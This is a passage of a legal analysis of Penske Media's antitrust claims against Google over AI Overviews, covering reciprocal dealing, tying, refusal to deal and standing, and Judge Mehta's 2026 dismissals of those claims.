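Google replied that publishers can make money from those visitors too. Penske Media cited Judge Mehta's 2024 finding in the government's case that social media sites "are not adequate substitutes" for general search engines. The finding helped Penske, but it concerned where people choose to search, whereas Penske's market concerned where publishers choose to get visitors. A publisher might consider a reader from Facebook a fair replacement for one from Google, even if that reader would never use Facebook to search.

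Google's more basic objection was that it did not sell traffic. Visits result from users' decisions to click, and Google charges publishers nothing for them. Penske answered that publishers supplied content in exchange for traffic, and that a product can have a market without a price in money. Mehta had recognized a market for general search, which is free to users, and an appeals court had accepted the same principle in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023).

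Google also cited two appeals court decisions in which medical practices had failed to show that anyone sold patient referrals. Penske replied that those courts had ruled after seeing the evidence, and that a California court had accepted a market for physician referrals in 1995. The comparison shows the difficulty in Penske's position, because a family doctor may send patients to the same specialist for years, and the specialist may come to depend on them, without the doctor ever selling anything.

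Penske described Google as a dominant buyer as well as a dominant seller. Economists call a buyer with enough power to control the price a monopsonist. The company said that Google had never paid publishers for the content in its index, which was tolerable while they received visitors in return, but that Google then began taking the content for more purposes and sending fewer visitors, still without paying.

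The fall in what publishers received is better evidence of Google's buying power than the fact that Google paid them nothing, because smaller search engines also list web pages without paying, and both sides benefit. Penske's stronger comparison was with AI companies, some of which paid for uses that Google got for free. Penske argued that if there were several substantial search engines, a publisher could refuse one that demanded free content for AI and still get readers from the others.

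### The "forced choice" document

Google wrote publicly in July 2023 that publishers should have "choice and control over their content". Penske Media contrasted this with an internal Google document, made public in the government's case, which said the arrangement "is considered a forced choice". In its later brief, Penske treated this as an admission that publishers could not realistically leave search.

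Penske quoted only those five words, so it is unclear who considered the choice forced. A Google employee may have been giving the company's assessment or reporting what publishers thought. Either way, the document suggests that people at Google knew about the pressure, but it is weaker evidence that Google designed the arrangement to create it.

OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT testified that OpenAI lacked Google's "leverage" over publishers because it sent them less traffic. The chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc. complained that Google used one crawler for both search and AI, which "makes it unblockable for us".

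Google maintained that publishers remained free to leave its index. According to Penske Media, Google argued that any pressure to stay was "competitive pressure from other publishers" who wanted the same readers. Penske's original complaint gives this argument some support. In it, Penske predicted that even if Google offered a proper opt-out, publishers would join a "race to the bottom" because those that allowed AI uses would gain prominence over those that refused.

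Penske replied that publishers accepted these terms because of Google's unlawful power over search. It had the better argument on this point. Publishers would compete for readers however many search engines there were, but leaving a search engine is ruinous only if it controls most of the traffic. The internal document and the testimony would probably have been enough to take the question of coercion to trial. But Section 1 also required an agreement, and a company can put another under great pressure without the two agreeing to anything.

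### Penske's case for an agreement

A coerced agreement can still violate section 1; otherwise, a monopolist would be safest from liability when its customers had the least choice. Penske Media cited *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), in which an appeals court held that companies' giving in to a monopolist "after much financial pain" did not disprove an illegal tie. Penske argued that publishers had given in to Google in the same way, and that their industry-wide acceptance formed the "combination" that section 1 forbids.

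Google denied that it had made publishers an offer. In the passages Penske quoted, Google argued that it had never "promised to deliver" search traffic and could not make users click on links. It described the alleged arrangement as "mere unilateral conduct", meaning that each side had made its own decision.

Google relied partly on older cases about companies that bought from their own customers. In *United States v. Airco* (1974), the court found that one company had bought from another to "curry favor". In *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (1986), the motive was to "maintain good relations". Neither court treated a supplier's hope of keeping a customer's business as an agreement. In Google's view, publishers likewise opened their sites to Googlebot in the hope of getting visitors.

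Penske first replied on procedural grounds that those courts had ruled on full records, whereas Mehta had to accept Penske's factual allegations. It also argued that the facts differed because publishers and Google each gave something in return for what the other provided. Penske called this "a bilateral understanding", a phrase from *United States v. Empire Gas* (1975), a case Google had cited. It wrote that Google was obliged to provide search distribution that in fact led people to click, not to force anyone to click.

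Google's public statements were Penske's best evidence of such an understanding. Google had written of a "fundamental fair exchange" with the web, and it published guidance on what kinds of pages perform well in search. But in the blog post that mentioned the exchange, Google also told websites that they "gain free traffic". Penske could answer that "free" meant only that Google charged no money, but a company would not ordinarily describe something it had sold as "free traffic".

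Penske's brief quotes Microsoft, which wrote in February 2026 that the open web rested on "an implicit value exchange" between publishers and services such as search engines that helped people find their work. This supports Penske's point that the whole industry understood how the arrangement worked. But Microsoft was describing general practice on the web, which makes it harder to identify a particular agreement between Google and Penske.

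### How a court would have judged the agreement

Penske asked Mehta to treat the alleged agreement as illegal per se, as courts do with practices such as price-fixing. Penske explained that tying is illegal per se if the seller has market power over the first product and the arrangement affects more than a trivial amount of commerce in the second. The Supreme Court accepted about $200,000 as enough in *Fortner v. U.S. Steel* (1969), and Google's use of publishers' content would easily exceed that amount.

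Penske argued that reciprocal dealing deserved the same treatment. The Supreme Court had named it among the practices that concern antitrust law in *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), a merger case. *Betaseed v. U & I* (1982) was closer to Penske's situation. A sugar company was accused of requiring farmers who sold it their beets to buy its seed, and the appeals court for the western states analysed the arrangement much as it would a tie. But Penske took its definition of coercive dealing from *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990), a decision that the issuing court later vacated on other grounds.

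Penske was also asking the court to stretch the law beyond the beet case, which involved two clear purchases. The sugar company bought the farmer's crop, and the farmer bought seed, so the dispute was over whether the company could make one purchase a condition of the other. Penske first had to persuade the judge that Google's unpaid search listings were sales to publishers, and that a publisher made a sale to Google by failing to block its crawler.

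Google argued that the per se rule should not apply because courts had little experience with reciprocal dealing and AI Overviews had obvious benefits for users. It also cited decisions about new practices in technology markets, including *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). In that case the federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind Mehta, declined to apply the per se rule to Microsoft's bundling of software. Penske replied that the appeals court had ruled after a trial and that Mehta could not choose the right test without evidence. It also said it objected to how Google obtained the content for AI Overviews, not to their existence.

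Google probably had the stronger position on the per se rule, which spares a plaintiff from proving harm when judges already know what a practice does, because judges had never seen this one. But Penske did not need to win that point, because it also argued that the arrangement failed the rule of reason, under which courts examine actual effects. Under *Fotobom Media v. Google*, a 2024 decision of the federal trial court where Mehta sits, a plaintiff at this early stage need only "sketch the outline of the injury to competition" and support it with some facts.

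The harms Penske outlined included content prices below the competitive level, less original publishing, and fewer choices for everyone in the market. Google answered that it had not prevented any other company from buying Penske's content. In the railway example, the farm could still sell milk to other cafés. Penske argued that it did not have to show that Google had shut out other buyers, only that Google had used its power over search to get content on terms that were worse for publishers.

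To show that it was entitled to sue over those terms, Penske relied on *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft Foods* (2000), in which an appeals court recognized that suppliers suffer an antitrust injury when they are paid less than they would be in a competitive market. The decision was less helpful in showing that the underpayment came from reciprocal dealing, because the milk producers in that case alleged a conspiracy among buyers, a far more familiar violation.

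Penske claimed its loss of visitors as a second injury. Google argued that neither injury resulted from any harm that reciprocal dealing had done to competition. In reply, Penske cited *Antitrust Law*, the treatise by the legal scholar Phillip Areeda and his co-authors, for the principle that a violation can be a substantial cause of an injury even if other factors together contributed more. The principle helped Penske because its traffic had probably fallen for several reasons.

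### Google's right to refuse

Google also argued that it was free to refuse to do business on Penske's terms. It relied on *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the leading Supreme Court decision on refusals to deal. Verizon owned local telephone lines that its rivals needed, and a law firm that was a customer of one of those rivals accused Verizon of deliberately mishandling the rivals' orders. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forcing a monopolist to share what it has built can weaken everyone's incentive to invest and that judges are poorly placed to set the terms of sharing.

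Applied to Penske, the argument is that Google built its search engine and may decide what to offer websites. It offers them a listing in a search engine that includes AI answers. Penske wanted to be listed without having its articles used in those answers, and no general rule of antitrust law requires Google to offer that.

Penske Media replied that Google had not refused to deal with it. Google was willing to list its articles but attached a condition, and Penske was challenging that condition. Tying would never be illegal if a seller could defend it by pointing out that it was entitled to sell nothing.

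Two recent decisions supported this distinction. *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023) involved an insulation maker accused of threatening to cut off distributors that bought from a new competitor. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have considered the threats' practical effect instead of treating them as a simple refusal to deal. In the government's 2025 advertising technology case against Google, Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected what Penske called a near-identical argument. She wrote that conduct that "can be conceptualized as a conditional refusal to deal" does not automatically fall under *Trinko*.

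Penske also argued that *Trinko* protects companies from having to help their rivals, whereas Penske was a supplier. This was harder to reconcile with the rest of its case, which accused Google of becoming a publisher and competing with Penske for readers. Penske could be both a supplier and a rival, but the more it emphasized the competition, the more its demand for a better listing resembled a rival's request for help.

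As a fallback, Penske invoked an exception for a monopolist that abandons an established course of dealing. The exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains for ending a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. Penske argued that Google had likewise spent years encouraging publishers to open their sites and then changed the terms to its own advantage.

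Google answered that it had not ended any earlier course of dealing. This was largely true, because it still listed Penske's pages and sent readers to them, and Penske was complaining that the arrangement had become worse. Few businesses would offer generous terms if antitrust law then prevented them from offering less generous ones. Penske also cited *New York v. Meta* (2023) for its account of the exception, but the states that brought that case had lost it.

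Penske's argument was stronger on the dispute over conditions because its demand did not require Google to share an index or open its technology to anyone. Google's decision to introduce an opt-out from AI features in 2026 also suggests that a search engine can separate the use of content in search from its use in AI features without a judge designing the product.

### "An expectation is not an agreement"

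PPC Land reported that Mehta dismissed a similar suit against Google on 20 March 2026, six months before he dismissed Penske's. Two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had filed it in 2023. Penske's complaint borrowed a diagram from that suit to show what search engines exchange with users, advertisers and publishers.

The newspapers had called the arrangement tying. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, Mehta said it was more accurately described as "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another". He held that this was not tying as courts understand it, "coercive or not". His description sounds much like reciprocal dealing, the claim Penske had put first. But classifying the newspapers' theory this way did not mean he accepted that publishers and Google had an agreement.

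In September, Judge Mehta held that Penske had not alleged an agreement to trade content for traffic. According to Bryant, he wrote that the plaintiffs had pleaded only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic if they made their content available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," Mehta wrote, adding that it was "simply how a general search engine works". Rao (2026) reported in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that the same reasoning applied to the suit by the education company Chegg.

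In its original complaint, Penske Media said its exchange with Google carried an inherent "expectation" that Google's results pages would direct users to its sites. This reflected how publishers think about search, but it also made Google's defence easier.

The ruling fits how websites and search engines ordinarily work. Publishers let Googlebot crawl their sites because they want readers, and they would do so whether or not Google had promised any. Google crawls sites by default, and most site owners have never communicated with it about terms. If allowing crawling in the hope of getting visitors were enough to form an agreement, Google would have one with the owner of nearly every site in its index.

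It is also hard to say what would breach the agreement that Penske described. If Google changed its ranking system and moved Rolling Stone's review of wireless earbuds to the fifth page of results, Penske would lose almost all the traffic to that article. But it could not point to a number of visits, a position on the page or a length of time that Google had promised. In its brief, Penske described an obligation to supply distribution that leads to clicks, but it did not say how much.

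Penske's best reply is that antitrust law does not require an enforceable contract, and that an understanding reached through conduct can be enough. For example, a customer who takes a sweet from a shop's bowl and pays the posted price has made a deal without speaking. Google had published the terms on which it crawls, Penske had left its sites open for years in reliance on them, and both knew what the other was getting. Penske could reasonably argue that Mehta should have let it look for more evidence of that understanding in Google's files.

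This reply works better for the old exchange than for the new condition. Google and publishers may well have understood that access to pages would bring some traffic, but Penske also had to show an understanding that publishers would supply articles for AI answers in return for that traffic. By Penske's own account, Google simply began using pages it had already collected for another purpose, and publishers objected. Publishers arguably accepted the new terms by staying, as customers do when a bank changes its charges. But bank customers already have a contract, whereas Penske had to infer both the original deal and its amendment from not having blocked a crawler.

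Mehta's conclusion on section 1 therefore seems sound, at least on the facts that Penske alleged, although it fits awkwardly with the sympathy he showed publishers in 2025, when he described them as trapped because they could not leave Google. The two views are compatible because a publisher can have no realistic alternative to Google and still have no agreement with it. As a result, Penske's most persuasive evidence, including the "forced choice" document, concerned a question that no longer decided the claim.

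### The version that needed no agreement

Google's argument that it acted unilaterally could not by itself defeat the second version of the claim, because Section 2 applies to a company acting alone. In this count, Penske Media repeated the same allegations and added that free content lowered Google's costs and so helped it maintain its search monopoly.

Mehta dismissed this count along with the rest, but press coverage focused on the missing agreement and did not make clear how he dealt with reciprocal dealing under section 2. He may have decided that if Google did not sell traffic to publishers, it had no sale to attach a condition to. He could also have treated Google's conduct as a monopolist's lawful choice about how to run its own search engine.

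Google's two main defences supported each other. Under section 1, it helped Google to present its treatment of publishers as its own decision, made without any promise to them. Under section 2, the same description brought its conduct closer to the refusals to deal that *Trinko* protects. Penske's answer was the argument that had succeeded before Judge Brinkema, that a monopolist can break the law by attaching a condition to its dealings even where it could lawfully have refused to deal at all. But Penske still had to persuade Mehta that a place in Google's results was something Google supplied to publishers, not just the ordinary output of a search engine.

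## The claim that Google tied AI Overviews to search

Penske added a separate tying count in an amended complaint, which MLex reported on 4 December 2025. Its reciprocal dealing claim is that Google forced publishers to give it articles. In the tying count, Penske alleges that Google also forced people who use its search engine to take AI Overviews, and that publishers lost readers as a result.

Two events that autumn probably explain the addition. On 22 October a federal court in California let Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, proceed with a tying claim against Google. On 6 November Google asked Judge Mehta to dismiss Penske's original complaint, arguing that it did not "purchase" publishers' content or "sell" them traffic, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). A claim about search users avoided that argument,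 because Google plainly supplies them with search. Penske also brought the claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, so it did not need to show an agreement between Google and publishers.

Google responded to the amendment by moving to dismiss again on 12 January 2026. It told Mehta that Penske's lawyers, who also represented Chegg, were on their "fourth complaint" about the same conduct, according to MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026).

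### What makes a tie unlawful

A landlord engages in tying if he rents flats only to tenants who also buy his furniture. In reciprocal dealing, the customer must supply something to the seller rather than buy a second product, as the farm supplied milk to the railway.

Whether Google's conduct counts as a tie matters because courts have condemned ties for decades but have been more tolerant of sellers that insist on buying something from their customers. Judge Mehta made this point in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 20 March 2026, which dismissed a similar suit by two newspaper publishers. He cited the Areeda treatise, on which Penske had also relied, for the observation that courts had never applied the per se rule to such sellers and had attributed their demands to "hard bargaining".

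An unlawful tie has four elements, which Penske Media took from the *Fotobom* decision:

- The seller supplies two separate products.
- It has market power over the tying product, the one that customers want.
- Customers have no choice but to take the tied product as well.
- The arrangement shuts competitors out of a substantial volume of business in the tied product's market.

That is the per se test. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must also show that the tie substantially impedes competition overall. Penske argued that it met both standards. Google did not contest its power over search, which the government's case had already established, so the parties disputed the other three elements.

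### When are two things separate products?

The usual starting point for deciding whether two products are separate is *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), about a hospital that made surgical patients use one firm of anaesthetists. Patients wanted anaesthesia only with surgery, but they and their surgeons often chose an anaesthetist separately from the hospital. The Supreme Court therefore counted two products, explaining that the test is the "character of the demand" and not how closely two things work together. The hospital still won because it lacked market power.

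In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Court required enough demand for the second product to make it efficient for a company to supply it on its own. Direct evidence of this is often missing, so judges consider whether customers have asked for the products separately, whether competitors sell them that way, whether the defendant once did so itself, and how companies in similar markets sell such products.

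These signs are hard to interpret for integrated software. In *United States v. Microsoft*, which concerned Windows and the Internet Explorer browser, the appeals court worried that the test is backward-looking. When a company first combines two programs, a judge can see that people used to get them separately, but the benefits may not have appeared yet. The court also reasoned that if companies without market power all sell the same bundle, customers probably prefer it.

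Because Google search is free with or without an Overview, prices can't help show whether the two are separate products. If a shop sold shirts and ties only as sets, an economist could at least ask how much less people would pay for the shirt alone. People who dislike Overviews may also put up with them because they still want Google's links. Knowing that engineers can separate the two is little help either. The browser extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed Overviews and left the rest of the page working, but an ad blocker does the same to Google's ads.

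### Chatbots on one side, rival search engines on the other

Penske could point to a large and growing business in AI answers that came without a search engine. Fortune (2025) reported that chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity gave people concise answers instead of lists of links, while Google was building similar features into its main search product. Penske Media wrote that most of Google's competitors in generative AI, including OpenAI, did not offer a general search engine. Google's own AI Mode also omitted the ordinary results page.

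Penske also cited Mehta's statements from the government's search case. He had described generative AI products as a competitive threat to the traditional search engine, and in December 2025 he wrote that the two "are not completely interchangeable". According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, he had found that chatbots retrieve information much as search engines do but can also do other tasks, such as generating images.

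This is good evidence that chatbots and search engines are separate products, but Penske had to show that AI Overviews are a separate product from search. Google shows Overviews, unrequested, to people who are already searching. Someone who opens ChatGPT instead of Google wants a chatbot, but may not want an Overview without search results. AI Mode was a closer comparison, though Google could describe it as another way to search.

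Penske's argument from history was weaker. The company said that Google had for years supplied search alone, as "10 blue links", but it also said that Google had been adding answers to the results page since 2012. And the fact that people once used search without AI Overviews doesn't show whether many would want it that way now, just as past sales of cars without airbags don't show whether many buyers would want such cars today.

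Google argued that AI Overviews are just another way of presenting search results. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reported that Google compared them to featured snippets and knowledge panels, which it said courts had already accepted as lawful improvements. Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, tweeted that Google's lawyers repeatedly called AI Overviews a "product improvement" at a hearing before the ruling, according to Search Engine Journal. Kint thought Mehta seemed unreceptive, but the ruling did not bear out that impression.

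Google also argued that other search companies bundle AI answers with their results. This could be powerful evidence under the reasoning in *Microsoft*. A small search engine cannot force AI answers on its users, so if it includes them, it presumably thinks people want them.

Penske replied that Mehta could not consider this yet, because it relied on facts outside the complaint, and that the facts were in dispute anyway. Some search engines had no AI-assisted search and others let users turn it off. Penske quoted a help page on which DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that promotes itself on privacy, acknowledged that "not everyone wants AI in their browser or search results."

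DuckDuckGo was a more useful comparison than OpenAI. It suggests that some people want a search engine without AI answers and that a company can serve them by adding a switch to turn those answers off. But a feature that can be turned off is not necessarily a separate product, since people also turn off spelling suggestions. Penske would have needed evidence of how many people used the switch and whether they thought of AI answers as something they might get elsewhere.

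### What Penske took from *Yelp v. Google*

Yelp accused Google of using its search monopoly to push people towards Google's own results for local businesses. Bloomberg Law's *Yelp Advances Tying Claim in Google Search Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen had revived the claim after Yelp amended it. Penske relied on her decision mainly to show coercion, the third element.

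Van Keulen had drawn two inferences in Yelp's favour, as judges must at this stage. Google's terms of service forbid users to modify its services, so she inferred that users could not lawfully remove unwanted features from the results page. She also accepted that some people leave without clicking because they have "already consumed" what Google showed them. Penske applied both inferences to AI Overviews, adding that searches with an Overview were more likely to end without a click.

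The drop in clicks to other sites is doubtful evidence that Google coerces searchers into using AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen's experiment confirmed that Overviews reduce visits to other sites, but someone who reads an Overview and stops there may have found what they wanted. Google pointed out that nobody has to interact with an Overview.

Penske's better answer was that users had no choice. Google had cited *Robinson v. HP* (2025), in which people could buy an HP printer without HP ink, and *It's My Party v. Live Nation* (2016), in which many customers had bought the first product without the second. Penske said that Google's users had no such option because Google did not offer its search engine without AI Overviews. Users can ignore an Overview, but that doesn't make it optional, just as a customer who is required to buy a second product is still bound by that requirement if he never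 uses it. That customer has paid for the unwanted product, however, while a Google user who scrolls past an Overview has lost only a moment.

For the fourth element, Penske said that the tie shut publishers out of business in the online publishing market, where AI Overviews compete with their articles. It cited a projection that publishers would together lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue, and argued that such losses had already led publishers to produce less good work. Google replied that this market was far too broad, that publishers still appeared elsewhere on the results page, and that they could license their articles to anyone.

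Penske's choice of market made its case harder to make coherent. It compared AI Overviews with ChatGPT to show that they were a separate product from search, and placed them in the same market as Rolling Stone and Variety to show harm. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since an AI answer can compete with both a chatbot and a magazine. But a typical tying plaintiff sells a rival version of the tied product, as Netscape did when Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows. Another company offering AI answers would have fit that pattern better than Penske did.

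### "Every other type of search result"

Mehta dismissed the tying claim in September 2026 because Penske had not shown that search and AI Overviews were separate products, according to the Japanese trade site Media Innovation (久遠, 2026, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*). Mehta had explained his reasoning on the same question six months earlier, in the newspapers' case.

Those publishers first alleged a tie between search traffic and news content. They later admitted they had "inartfully pled" the claim, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*. They said they had meant that Google tied search to its Search Generative Experience, the earlier name for AI Overviews. Mehta refused to let them rewrite their complaint in a brief, but considered the new version anyway. He held that AI Overviews were an integrated feature of search,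 and noted that the newspapers' complaint had called them a search feature, alongside featured snippets.

He then applied the demand test in a footnote. A Google results page may contain ordinary links, ads, specialized results and an AI Overview, and he found it hard to imagine demand for any one of these separate from demand for Google Search as a whole. He wrote that if AI Overviews were a separate product, "every other type of search result Google delivers" would potentially be one too.

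Penske had pleaded the claim better than the newspapers had. Mehta thought the newspapers had done little more than assert that the products were separate, whereas Penske gave reasons. The newspapers also struggled to identify a buyer of both products, because they claimed to buy only search traffic themselves. Penske avoided this problem by treating search users as the buyers. But Mehta's footnote was about what search users want, so it applied equally to Penske's version.

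His reason makes practical sense. Google constantly changes its results page, and each change pushes some website's link down. If every box on the page were a separate product, anyone who lost traffic to one could accuse Google of tying, and judges would spend years reviewing page layouts. Mehta had also noted in the newspapers' case that antitrust discovery is expensive, which is a reason to dismiss weak claims early.

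As a matter of tying law, though, the argument is too broad. Combining two separate products is not illegal tying unless the plaintiff also proves the other elements. A court could accept that people want weather forecasts or restaurant reviews on their own without holding Google liable for displaying them. And if anything Google puts on its results page becomes part of search, Google could add a ticket shop or an entire magazine and be safe from a tying claim. That is close to deciding whether products are separate by how they function together, an approach the Supreme Court rejected in *Jefferson Parish*, which Mehta cited in the same footnote.

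The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Yelp*. Local business listings are among Google's specialized results, so on Mehta's view they would probably be part of search too, and Yelp's claim would fail. Neither judge's decision binds the other. Yelp may have the easier case, because people clearly look for local reviews separately and Yelp has a business supplying them.

Mehta could have reached the same result on the narrower ground that Penske's evidence of separate demand was mostly about chatbots. Even that decision would be open to challenge, because Penske had argued, citing *Eastman Kodak*, that whether products are separate is a question of fact, and had pointed to rival search engines that let users search without AI answers. Its evidence was thin, but a plaintiff at this stage has not yet been able to ask Google how many users wanted to turn Overviews off.

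The ruling on AI Overviews does not settle the status of Google's other AI products. In the March decision, Mehta wrote that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product", because it does not appear on the results page and Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT. The newspapers' claim about Gemini failed because they had not bought two products. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) incorrectly reported that the claim failed because the newspapers had not shown either Gemini or AI Overviews to be separate from search.

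AI Mode is part of Google Search, unlike Gemini. But it replaces the ordinary results, while AI Overviews appear among them, so it is harder to call AI Mode another type of result. A tying claim about Gemini or AI Mode would face a different obstacle, because people can search Google without using either. That obstacle would no longer apply to AI Mode if Google made it the only way to search.

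## The claims that Google protected its search monopoly and extended it into publishing

Penske's remaining section 2 claims concerned what Google gained by using publishers' articles for free. In its monopoly maintenance claim, Penske argued that getting articles for free would help Google keep its search monopoly as people moved to AI answers. In its leveraging and attempted monopolization claims, it argued that Google was using its power over search to take over online publishing. For all of these claims, Penske had to show that Google was shutting out competitors and that the law allowed a publisher to sue over it. It did not have to show an agreement between Google and publishers.

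### How free articles could protect a search engine

Some people at Google saw AI as a threat to its search engine well before ChatGPT. Penske Media quoted a 2018 message in which Eric Lehman, then a senior Google engineer, warned that another company, perhaps even a startup, could build a language system that beat Google at finding relevant results. Google had far more data than its rivals about what people searched for and clicked, but Lehman thought a system trained on ordinary text could do without much of it.

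If he was right, cheap access to good text would become a valuable advantage, and Penske's theory was that Google had such access because of its existing monopoly. Google got publishers' articles for free, while OpenAI, Perplexity and other AI companies paid some publishers for licences, so similar answers were more expensive for them to produce. People would therefore stay with Google, publishers would keep depending on it for readers, and Google could keep taking their articles for free.

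Penske's best evidence of this imbalance was testimony by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, that his company lacked Google's leverage over publishers. Turley was not a neutral witness, since OpenAI stood to gain from restrictions on Google, but he was well placed to describe his own company's bargaining position. Penske inferred that this weaker leverage limited OpenAI's ability to compete, which goes beyond the testimony it quoted.

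Penske overstated the testimony of another witness, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, even more. It wrote that Microsoft had predicted that search and publishing would merge and that Google would dominate the combination. In the passage Penske quoted, Nadella said only that language models would fundamentally change search.

The theory is weakest on rivals' costs. Penske's complaint accused Google of "raising the costs of rivals", but it is hard to see how Google's free use of a Variety article makes the article more expensive for OpenAI, whose bill would stay the same if Google started paying. In its February 2026 brief, Penske wrote more carefully that Google increased its competitors' "relative costs". But that gap opened because Google's own costs were low, and low costs are usually welcome under antitrust law. Penske also suggested in the complaint that Google's conduct might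 even make articles cheaper for others, since companies would have less reason to pay a fair price if Google paid nothing.

Google argued that it had merely lowered its costs, which the law encourages. Penske replied that lower costs deserve protection only when they lead to more competition, better products and lower prices. It said Google's savings had the opposite effect because they came from coercing publishers, who then produced less and worse work.

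Google also said that it had not stopped any other search engine from getting the same articles for free. Penske pointed to the licensing deals, which Microsoft, the owner of Bing, had also signed. But Penske's complaint said only that "some" rivals had to pay more, and that AI companies were paying some publishers and not others. Rivals could therefore also have been getting a great deal of text for free.

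Penske also did not show that the extra cost was big enough to protect a monopoly. It cited an estimate that OpenAI's deal with the German publisher Axel Springer was worth "tens of millions" of dollars. If each of the roughly 50 known licensing deals cost $50 million, a figure used here only to illustrate scale, the total would be $2.5 billion, divided among several buyers. That could matter to a small AI company. But the complaint also quoted Judge Mehta's finding that companies developing generative AI were spending or raising hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought they were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

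In 2021, Google paid $26.3 billion under the contracts that Judge Mehta held illegal, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The contracts also affected rivals directly, because Bing lost its best chance of being used on any phone that came with Google as its default search engine.

Penske added that search would get worse, because publishers who lost readers would produce less for Google to find. Google called this "sky-is-falling hyperbole", and Penske answered that its prediction was ordinary supply and demand. The prediction is plausible, but a shortage of good articles would presumably hurt Bing and ChatGPT too, so the shortage does not explain how Google would keep its lead over them.

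Google's broader defence was that AI Overviews improved its product. Penske responded that a monopolist can exclude rivals through product design, as the appeals court had found in *United States v. Microsoft*. Microsoft had, among other things, removed the usual way to uninstall its browser from Windows, which discouraged computer makers from installing a competing one. Google's use of Penske's articles did not obstruct other search engines in a comparable way.

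Penske also had a simpler version of the claim, which did not require proving that free content excluded anyone. It argued that Google could demand free articles only because of its illegally maintained monopoly, and that Penske was therefore a victim of the violation Mehta had already found. This version avoided the weak argument about costs but made antitrust standing the main obstacle.

### Why a publisher has trouble suing over a search monopoly

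Antitrust law limits who can sue because a monopoly's effects spread widely and a successful plaintiff recovers three times its losses. When a monopolist drives a rival out of business, the rival's employees, landlord and suppliers may also lose money. If they could all sue, courts would face many overlapping claims over one violation.

The Supreme Court set out the main requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), which is that a plaintiff's injury has to come from whatever makes the conduct unlawful. Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had taken over failing bowling alleys. Competing alleys said that the takeovers were illegal and had cost them the customers they would have gained if the failing alleys had closed. The Court rejected their claim because they were complaining about more competition rather than less.

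Federal judges in Washington ask whether the plaintiff takes part in the market where competition has suffered and whether it was hurt there. They also consider how direct the injury is, how speculative the damages are, and whether others were hurt more directly. Customers and competitors usually meet these tests, but suppliers often don't.

Suppose a restaurant chain illegally drives every other restaurant out of a town. The owners of those restaurants can sue, and so can diners who now pay more. A farmer who sold vegetables to the closed restaurants has also lost money, but courts treat the restaurants as the direct victims. The farmer would have a better case if all the restaurants had secretly agreed to pay less for vegetables, because that agreement would have suppressed competition in the market where he sells.

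Penske was neither a rival search engine nor an ordinary search user, so it described its place in the market in three other ways. It called itself a supplier because Google needed its articles to answer queries. It also said that Google's search monopoly made Google the dominant buyer of articles for search, and that Google underpaid Penske in that market. Google objected that an injury in that market did not count towards a claim about competition between search engines. Penske replied that Google's dealings with users and publishers were "two sides of the same market".

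That reply is economically sound, because a company that eliminates rival search engines also eliminates other outlets to which a publisher could offer its work. Penske compared itself to the authors in *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022), in which a judge blocked a merger of two book publishers because it would have reduced authors' advances. But those authors sold their books to publishers that bid against each other, whereas search engines generally index pages without paying.

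Penske also described itself as a buyer of search traffic that gave Google its articles in exchange. As a buyer, it could complain that Google was giving it fewer readers for the same content. This argument depended on Penske's disputed claim that its relationship with Google was a trade.

Its fallback was *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). Carol McCready's health plan covered psychotherapy from psychiatrists but generally not from psychologists. When the plan refused to reimburse her for seeing a psychologist, she sued, alleging that the insurer had conspired with psychiatrists. The psychologists were the intended victims, but the Supreme Court let McCready sue because refusing to reimburse patients was how the alleged conspirators took business from psychologists. The Court called her injury "inextricably intertwined" with theirs.

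Penske said that Google likewise harmed other search engines by refusing to pay publishers. But the comparison to McCready fails for the same reason as the argument about costs. Each time Blue Shield refused to reimburse patients for seeing psychologists, it gave them a reason to leave those psychologists, whereas Google takes nothing from OpenAI by failing to pay Rolling Stone.

Penske had a better case on some of the other considerations. Its unpaid licence fees were a direct loss, and Google did not argue that compensating Penske would mean paying twice for the same injury. Penske also argued that nobody was better placed to sue. That may be true of its own unpaid fees, but a rival search engine or an AI company would be a more obvious plaintiff for a claim that Google held back its competitors.

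### *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*

Five weeks after Penske filed its brief, Mehta ruled on many of the same arguments in the case brought by two local newspaper publishers. Helena World Chronicle publishes the 155-year-old Helena World in Arkansas and an online title, the Monroe County Argus, while Emmerich Newspapers, based in Mississippi, has 25 print newspapers and 22 websites (Tobitt, 2026, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*). The two companies sued on behalf of themselves and all American publishers of online news whose sites Google had indexed since November 2019.

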